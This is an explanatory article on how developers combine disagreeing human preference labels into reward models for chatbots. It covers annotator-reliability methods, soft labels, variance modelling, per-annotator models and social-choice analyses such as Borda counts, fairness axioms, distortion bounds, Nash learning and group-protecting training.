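Developers rarely know the right answers, so they can't check each annotator's work against them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers note the same details and nobody knows the truth.

Their solution works because reliable annotators agree with each other more often. Two annotators who err independently, with reliabilities p and q, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

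agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which we can rewrite as

2 · agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In the example, the good annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand sides are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the good annotator,

(2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 90%. The same equations then give 60% for the other two.

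The equations also have a solution in which 2p − 1 is −0.8 and all three annotators are usually wrong. The labels can't rule this out, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. The estimates also need a lot of data, since measuring an agreement rate of 52% to within a percentage point takes about 2,500 shared pairs.

With many annotators who each judge only some of the pairs, developers use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

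1. For each pair, take A's share of the votes as a first estimate of the probability that A is right.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their labels match these probabilities.
3. Recalculate the probabilities, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Raykar and colleagues estimate two rates for each radiologist, because someone who rarely misses a cancer may still raise many false alarms. They train a classifier at the same time, and its prediction from the scan counts as one more vote. One rate per annotator is usually enough for comparisons shown in random order.

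The weak point is the assumption that annotators err independently. If the two weaker annotators in the example always made the same mistakes, their two votes would count as only one, and the odds for A would be 6 to 1. Shared habits can do more damage. If most annotators favour the longer answer and one checks the facts, the majority will agree with each other, so the algorithm will rate them as reliable and the fact-checker as unreliable. It would also rate someone with unusual tastes as unreliable, because it measures reliability by agreement.

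### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method estimates the answer to each question separately. Comparisons are connected, since a win for A over B and one for B over C are both evidence about A and C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model in a method they call Crowd-BT. If σ(d) is again the Bradley–Terry probability and η is the annotator's reliability, then

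P(first preferred) = η · σ(d) + (1 − η) · σ(−d)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. One with η = 0.5 picks each answer half the time whatever the gap in reward, so their labels don't affect the rewards. If η is 0, perhaps because the annotator misread the instructions, the model reverses every label.

The formula also limits the damage from slips. If the current gap is 5 and an annotator picks the worse answer, the ordinary loss has a gradient of size 0.99 that narrows the gap. With η = 0.9, the gradient is only 0.05, because the choice is much more likely to be a slip than a real preference.

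Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity as Dawid and Skene's method, since reversing all the rewards and all the reliabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged. Chen and colleagues normally start by assuming every annotator is perfectly reliable. In a simulation where annotators were right only a third of the time on average, the resulting ranking put 11% of pairs in the right order. Starting instead from each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers raised that to 90%.

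They also tested the method on real judgements from 624 people, who made 12,728 comparisons between pairs of texts, choosing the one that was harder to read. They then checked the resulting rankings against known reading levels. With the same regularisation for every method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, ordinary Bradley–Terry 68.2%, and Bradley–Terry trained on majority verdicts 66.9%. Crowd-BT's improvement is small, probably because most annotators were good and none judged more than 40 pairs, which is too few to estimate reliability precisely. Majority vote did worst at every level of regularisation they tried. It turns a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split into the same label, so it loses information even when there is a right answer.

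### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split. If three of five annotators choose A, the label is 0.6 and the loss is

L = −[0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p = 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. The majority label is the same as the label for a unanimous vote, so training on it pushes the gap towards infinity.

Developers don't have to calculate the share themselves. If they train on the five labels separately, the losses add up to

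−3 · log p − 2 · log(1 − p) = 5L

which is lowest at the same gap. The factor of 5 matters only when some pairs have more annotators than others, because those pairs then count for more unless the developer averages the losses. Training on one label picked at random, as *ResponseRank* does with MultiPref, also gives L on average. So a dataset with one annotator per pair has the same target as a soft label, only with more noise.

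Training on majority labels gives a reward model a different target. Suppose the model can distinguish a group of similar pairs from other pairs, and five annotators drawn at random from the population judge each pair in the group. The table shows the reward gap the model would learn from the majority verdicts.

| People who prefer A | Gap from soft labels | Pairs on which most of five choose A | Gap from majority labels |
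|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 87% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 99% | 4.8 |

Majority vote keeps the right answer ahead but roughly doubles the gap between the two answers, and larger panels would widen it further. The wider gap is a fault if the split among annotators reflects what people want, but it is closer to the truth if the dissenters are wrong.

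In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same data. Human annotators labelled three of the four datasets, and ten reward models labelled the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table shows RewardBench results for all four datasets with the smallest base model (1 billion parameters), and for MultiPref with every model size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

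| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

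Models trained on soft labels are not consistently more accurate than those trained on majority labels, but they usually give better probabilities. RewardBench is a hard test for soft labels because each pair has only one correct answer, so a prediction of 60% is never the best one. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preference votes, the models trained on MultiPref's majority labels had Brier scores between 0.275 and 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. With soft labels, the scores were between 0.234 and 0.248. An exception was the largest model trained on HelpSteer2, which did better on PPE-P with majority labels.

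These experiments probably understate the difference between the two approaches, since Fang and colleagues discarded every pair on which the votes were evenly split.

### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A soft label of 0.5 can mean that annotators have no preference or that they have strong but opposing ones. Suppose two MultiPref annotators find A significantly better and two find B significantly better, while on another pair all four declare a tie. If ties count as half a vote for each side, both pairs get a label of 0.5 and a reward gap of zero.

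Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by predicting each answer's mean reward and how much the reward varies from person to person. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a normal distribution. They treat a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The table shows the resulting predictions for two answers with the same mean reward.

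| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

They tested whether reward models could identify new pairs on which annotators would strongly disagree. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model predicts more disagreement for a randomly chosen pair on which annotators strongly disagreed than for a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary Bradley–Terry models, they treated a small difference between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement.

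| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The second row is a problem for soft labels, since training on all the labels is equivalent to using them. This training made the model more cautious in general but didn't help it recognise the pairs that would divide people. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model's average confidence in its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%. Divided pairs often differ conspicuously, such as a long answer against a short one, so a small gap may be the wrong sign to look for.

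Predicting the variance helps, and the model was as good as the others at choosing the preferred answer. But 0.615 is still far from reliable. A third design did slightly better on HelpSteer2, with 0.648. It predicts how likely each score from 1 to 5 is and flags answers that could easily get either a 1 or a 5.

### Why comparisons don't determine the variance

Zhang and colleagues could estimate the variance because their annotators had graded the strength of each preference. Comparisons that record only the winner are not enough. With mean rewards r₁ and r₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the choice rate is

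P(first preferred) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each answer. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the first answer wins 76% of the time. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 gives the same rate. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training avoids this ambiguity of scale by fixing the amount of noise in advance. A typical dataset also has only one choice rate for each pair, from which the model would have to estimate two means and two standard deviations.

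Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels for each answer, which record whether its felt value exceeds a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. We can think of the bars as "acceptable" and "excellent". Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of the shares of people who place the answer above each bar, so that Φ(z₁) is the share for the low bar. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 69% of people place an answer above the low bar and 31% place it above the high one, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the shares for another answer are 98% and 2%, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.5. People mostly agree that this second answer is acceptable but not excellent, while they disagree more about the first. A single bar would give only one equation, which isn't enough to find both the mean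 and the standard deviation.

In simulations where the anchor labels came from the true felt values, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Anchors also made the reward models trained on real data more accurate. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench with anchors, compared with 73.2% when it predicted a mean and a variance without them.

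However, these anchors came from models rather than people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each answer once, and the researchers placed the bars so that a quarter of the scores fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one. The estimated variance may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict one judge's score rather than how much people disagree. The gain in accuracy could also come from the extra information in the judges' scores and have little to do with modelling the variance. The three judges themselves scored between 81.7% and 93.1% on RewardBench, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry models were not given their scores. Asking several people whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent would be a much better test.

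### Models of individual annotators

A large variance shows that people disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show which people like it. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. If their choices go into one dataset that doesn't record who made each choice, a model trained on it learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

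Suppose each person gives their favourite a reward of 4, lukewarm coffee 3 and the opposite extreme 0. Between lukewarm and hot, the iced-coffee drinker picks lukewarm 95% of the time and the hot-coffee drinker picks it 27% of the time, which averages 61%. Lukewarm beats iced at the same rate, so it gets the highest reward although it is nobody's favourite. Penalising answers with high variance would only strengthen the preference for lukewarm coffee, because both drinkers give it the same reward.

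Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with sentences. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, and a model trained on their pooled choices wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers could separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

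If the dataset records who gave each label, a reward model can have a shared network and a separate output for each annotator. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried this on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. One model learned from majority labels, one learned from soft labels, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The researchers averaged those outputs to get a verdict.

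| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The separate outputs made the model less confident in its mistakes but also less accurate on contested posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method recovers what majority vote discards. The test doesn't really support this, because it scores each model against a single label per post, which on contested posts is usually the majority's. A model that correctly predicted a dissenter's label would score lower for it. Averaging the outputs also discards the individual predictions, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer test would check whether each output predicts its own annotator's labels on new posts.

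The main obstacle for chatbots is the shortage of data from each person. Muhumuza and colleagues needed at least 50 labelled posts from each annotator. The 6,400 annotators behind HelpSteer3-Preference averaged only about 25 judgements each, and a new chatbot user has given none.

### Why annotators disagree

Soft labels, variances and individual models are worth using only if most disagreement is not just error. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs that annotators disagreed on from both datasets and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

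| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as with poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's qualities, and the other imitates its command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and asking ten more annotators wouldn't show which one this user meant.

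Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve individual preferences or unclear requests. This is the best evidence so far against the usual view that dissent is noise, but the researchers judged the reasons for disagreement by reading the pairs themselves and didn't ask the annotators. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6.

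A disagreement about length can also involve an error. The HelpSteer3-Preference instructions rank correctness above length, so an annotator who picks a shorter but less accurate answer has broken the rules, even if the choice reflects a real preference. That label is wrong if the developer wants to know how well answers meet a written standard, but as useful as any other label if the developer wants to know what people like.

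Muhumuza and colleagues have evidence that carelessness is not the main cause of disagreement in HateXplain, where annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the cases where two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, both had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. They were evidently relying on mostly the same words but had different thresholds for hatefulness. Comparisons would remove some of this disagreement, because two people with different thresholds can still agree on which of two posts is more hateful.

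A developer who replaces a panel of annotators with one language-model judge gets little indication of which pairs would have divided the panel. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where people were divided and on 73.1% of those where they agreed.

### Experts and crowdworkers

If dissent is mostly random error, it shouldn't matter much which group of competent people a developer hires. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so there is often no expert majority. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending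 on the rule for resolving splits within a group.

Annotator error alone could produce the 9.2%, even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. Suppose every item has a right answer and every annotator, expert or not, finds it 82% of the time. Two annotators who agree are then both wrong about 5% of the time, and two such pairs name opposite winners on about 9% of the items. A better test would regroup the same four people into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs contradict each other just as often, expertise doesn't explain the contradictions.

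Jha's experiment with language-model judges is better evidence that crowdworkers and experts differ systematically. All three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the crowdworkers differed from the experts only in being less careful, the judges should have agreed with them less often.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers made no difference to the ranking of the six chatbots in MultiPref. A chatbot's win rate averages over thousands of comparisons, so most reversals cancel out. The switch moved each win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and two neighbours in the ranking trade places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If K models are evenly spaced,

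P(two neighbours swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

P(at least one swap) = 1 − (1 − P(two neighbours swap))^(K − 1)

More models in the same range of win rates means smaller gaps and more chances for a swap.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Two given neighbours swap | At least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

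Jha trusts these figures because resampling the real data also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. The match is probably a coincidence, since the real models are not evenly spaced. Their gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, for which the same formula gives a 61% chance of at least one swap. The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful, but a ranking with many closely matched models is clearly more likely to depend on who judged.

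Jha suspects that reward models are more vulnerable to reversals than rankings are, because they learn from individual pairs. This is true only of some reversals. Random reversals partly cancel in a reward model too, because it pools evidence from similar pairs. But if experts consistently prefer accuracy and crowdworkers consistently prefer a friendly tone, the reversals don't cancel, and the reward model will learn the preferences of whichever group the developer hired.

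### Separating errors from differences

Disagreement between annotators is evidence that their preferences differ only if it exceeds the rate at which they disagree with their own earlier choices. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choice on only 68% of pairs. Two people with identical preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree on about 68% of pairs.

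Developers can also check whether an annotator's dissent is predictable from their other choices. If an annotator who chose the shorter answer in most earlier pairs does so again, a model of that annotator will predict the choice, and there is little reason to treat it as a slip. Dissent that no model can predict this way is more likely to be noise.

Developers can use pairs with known answers to check how reliable each annotator is about facts. If someone often picks the wrong sum or the wrong capital city, the developer can give their votes on factual questions less weight. The same person's choice between two poems should still count in full, so a single reliability score for each annotator, as in Crowd-BT, is too crude for a dataset that mixes factual questions with matters of taste.

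## Combining annotators as a vote

If two annotators want different things from a chatbot, more careful labelling won't make their labels agree. Any rule that combines their labels into a single reward also determines how far the result reflects each annotator's preferences, as a voting rule does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates training methods using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

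Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer in the left-hand column wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But if everyone's choices go into one dataset, with each pair shown equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The fitted rewards are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

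### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda count

The last column of the table is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it as a voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that rewards fitted to pooled comparisons always rank the options by Borda count.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes from the labels cancel out, so for every option

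average predicted win rate = average observed win rate

In the example, the model predicts that A beats B 33% of the time and C 69% of the time. The true rate is 51% against both, so each prediction is wrong, but their average is right. An option with a higher reward always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the option that wins more often on average must get the higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every option, but developers train reward models under very different conditions. The result can still apply roughly to kinds of answer, for example if A, B and C stand for blunt, balanced and evasive answers that recur across thousands of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the Borda order in a simulation with simple numerical options but did not test how closely a large reward model follows it across real prompts.

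### Whether B should win

B is arguably the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe choosing such compromises as both the Borda count's main attraction and the source of the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The lukewarm coffee in Dumoulin and colleagues' example wins in the same way.

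If 51% of people rank answer A above answer B and the rest rank B above A, either answer can have the higher average value, depending on how strongly people feel. If A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the others value A at 0 and B at 1, then A averages 0.51 and B averages 0.95. With the same rankings, if A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the others value A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, then A averages 0.71 and B averages 0.35.

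The Borda count can fail to rank an option first even when a majority prefers it to every alternative and it has the highest average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 for B, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. The Borda count still ranks B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

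Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless, in that the pooled rewards rank options by average utility, if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option. This fails when an option matters a great deal to a few people. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out. Borda count and majority vote agree when there are only two options, so the example is an objection to both.

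### The answers shown can change the winner

B's victory depends on C, even though nobody ranks C first, because B wins every comparison with C and this raises its average. If a chatbot supplies the candidate answers at random, B comes first only when C makes up more than 2% of them. Below that, A comes first. A developer who filters out poor answers before the annotators see them could therefore reverse the order of the good ones.

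Language models make this problem worse because they tend to write many versions of the same answer. Twenty paraphrases of C would count as twenty separate alternatives to compare with B. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that the Bradley–Terry loss can be reweighted to make the rewards robust to near-duplicates.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A wins. Paid annotators who will never use the chatbot have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in its answers might do it.

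Taking a majority vote on each pair before training leads to a different rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks options by their Copeland score, the number of other options that each one beats by majority. A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A comes first. However, this result requires each label to record the majority preference of the whole population. A panel of five drawn from that population would choose A over B only 52% of the time. B would win about 74% of its comparisons on average, so training on many such panels' verdicts would still put B first.

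### Fairness conditions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test training methods against conditions, or axioms, that a fair voting rule might have to meet. Their two main ones are:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking (provided that the reward model can represent it).

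The pooled reward breaks the second condition in the worked example, where the majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C on every pair. But this isn't clearly a fault, because anyone who thinks the compromise should win will reject the condition.

Breaking the first condition is much harder to defend. A reward model can't break it when every answer has its own reward, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues proved that a model can break it with a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of an answer by a fixed weight and adds the results. The last layer of a typical reward model computes a linear reward from the features the rest of the network produces.

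A simplified version of their example has three answers and two features.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and value warmth three times as much, while 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They compare three answers. The long answer has one more unit of detail than the medium one, which has one more unit each of detail and warmth than the short one. The longer answer wins 60% of the time in every pair, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The two gaps can be equal only if warmth has a weight of zero, and the fitted weight for detail is 0.27.

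Both the majority and the minority prefer a new answer with 0.1 less detail and 0.05 more warmth than the short answer. The majority values the change at −0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the minority prefers less detail. But the reward model scores the new answer 0.027 lower than the short one.

Ge and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even when annotators have compared the two answers, and that using another standard convex loss doesn't prevent them. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, find an incorrect value in the published proof but note that the result holds once the value is corrected.

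Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills a ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule meets both conditions if each annotator's ranking fits some linear reward. It also guarantees that an answer most annotators rank first comes first, and that the winner never loses its place by gaining support.

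The rule needs the majority's choice on every pair of candidates, which means almost 500,000 pairs for 1,000 answers. It also only ranks the candidates, while reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the rewards. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

### Replies from 2026

Unanimous preferences can lose even when the reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, as real reward models are. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded weights. But the counterexamples grow with the model, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 answers. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a reward model large enough for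 the answers at hand would respect every unanimous preference among them.

Their positive result is that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences, under suitable assumptions, if the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and by the same amount. It can still violate pairwise majority consistency. No real dataset is so regular, but the result suggests adding pairs that differ in directions the dataset lacks. In the example with long and short answers, no pair differed only in warmth, and adding such pairs would have given warmth a positive weight.

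Nasipuri and colleagues take the comparisons as given. They let each answer's reward deviate from the linear formula and calculate the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. These deviations exist only for answers in the dataset, so a second version of the method drops them and looks for a linear reward that violates the axioms less often. On a dataset of real deliberations, this version produced 16% fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training.

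### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much worse off people could be on average because the developer saw only comparisons. In their model, each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward gap of k times the difference in utility. A larger k means more consistent choices. The distortion of a training method is then

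distortion = average utility of the best allowed policy / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that another policy could have given people three times as much utility on average.

No method can avoid some distortion if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose k = 5, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, and everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special answer then wins about half of its comparisons, because the 20% choose it almost every time and everyone else chooses against it only 62% of the time. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so a developer can't identify the special answer from the labels, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

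Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. If the policy may drift as far as it likes from the starting model, the distortion of a pooled reward is at most D(k)², and at least about k when k is large.

| k | Lowest possible guarantee, D(k) | Upper limit for a pooled reward, D(k)² |
|---|---|---|
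| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Pooled rewards can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. The worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Suppose, for example, that nearly every comparison involves an excellent answer that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards of two ordinary answers then depend on how each does against the excellent one, and hardly at all on which ordinary answer people prefer. But the policy can't move far enough from the starting model to give the excellent answer, so these rewards determine which ordinary answer it favors.

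This worst case occurs only when annotators see answers very unlike those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled rewards can be when the two sets of answers match, which is another reason to follow Lambert's advice to collect comparisons on the model's own answers.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any allowed rival at least half of the time on average. It does not use a reward. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to vary its answers at random. If preferences form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the policy gives each of the three options a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

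Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly D(k), with or without a limit on drift and however the developer chooses the pairs. The proof compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons. Since the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the range of possible utilities, this win rate puts a floor under the Nash policy's average utility:

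average utility of the Nash policy ≥ average utility of the best policy / D(k)

The guarantee depends on people being inconsistent. D(k) grows without limit as their choices become more reliable, because reliable choices don't show how strongly anyone feels. In the worked example, where everyone always chooses the option they prefer, Nash learning gives A, however little its supporters prefer it to B. Suppose instead that k = 5 and A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9. They would then choose A only 62% of the time. If the others value B at 1 and A at 0, A's overall win rate against B falls to 32%, and Nash learning gives B.

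Nash learning also takes more resources to run. The developer needs a model that predicts the winner of any pair, and has to train the policy against a rival policy instead of a fixed score. The guarantee covers only the average over everyone, so a group with unusual preferences can still do badly.

### Protecting groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* puts the worst-off group first. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use an expectation–maximisation algorithm to sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and fit a reward for each group. They then train one policy to maximise

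the lowest group's average reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

They tested training without this protection on film reviews, with a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted short text. Ordinary training on a single reward taught GPT-2, a small language model, to write very positive text and ignore the minority's preference.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of a group's ideal, by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but any single policy falls short for at least one group when groups want different things. That includes the policy *MaxMin-RLHF* produces, so the method can only change how the shortfall is divided among groups.

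The method has two serious drawbacks. First, a group of 1% gets as much protection as one of 99%, and so does a group of careless annotators if the algorithm separates them from the rest. Second, to find the worst-off group, the developer has to compare rewards between groups, but the annotators' comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit the comparisons equally well, but could make the other group look worse off on every prompt.

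Giving each group its own policy avoids the compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning in this way, so that a chatbot can answer differently depending on what it knows about the user. Groups may overlap, as when one person is both a parent and a coffee expert. With enough data, the method guarantees a distortion of at most D(k) for every group at once. When the members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

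The first test of the new method simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning was worse for its worst-off group than no training. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the new method scored 1.07 and ordinary Nash learning 1.36.

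These results show that averages can hide losses for particular groups, even with something as simple as coffee. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which have far more than six possible answers. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. A developer would have to decide which groups count and know which ones each user belongs to. The developer would also need more data to cover small groups, since a group that makes up 5% of users supplies only one comparison in twenty.

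The table applies each rule to the original example, ignoring any limit on drift. For *MaxMin-RLHF*, it assumes that everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0.

| Rule | Answer given | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (Borda) | B | comparisons from anyone, without names |
| Copeland | A | the population's majority on every pair |
| Nash learning | A | win rates for pairs and a rival to train against |
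| *MaxMin-RLHF* | A a third of the time, B two thirds | groups whose rewards are on a common scale |
| A policy for each group | A for the 51%, B for the 49% | each user's group |

### The case for a written standard

Others reject the idea of a vote. They think developers hire annotators to apply a standard, so a label that departs from it is a mistake, however many annotators agree on it. The instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, set such a standard by ranking correctness above length.

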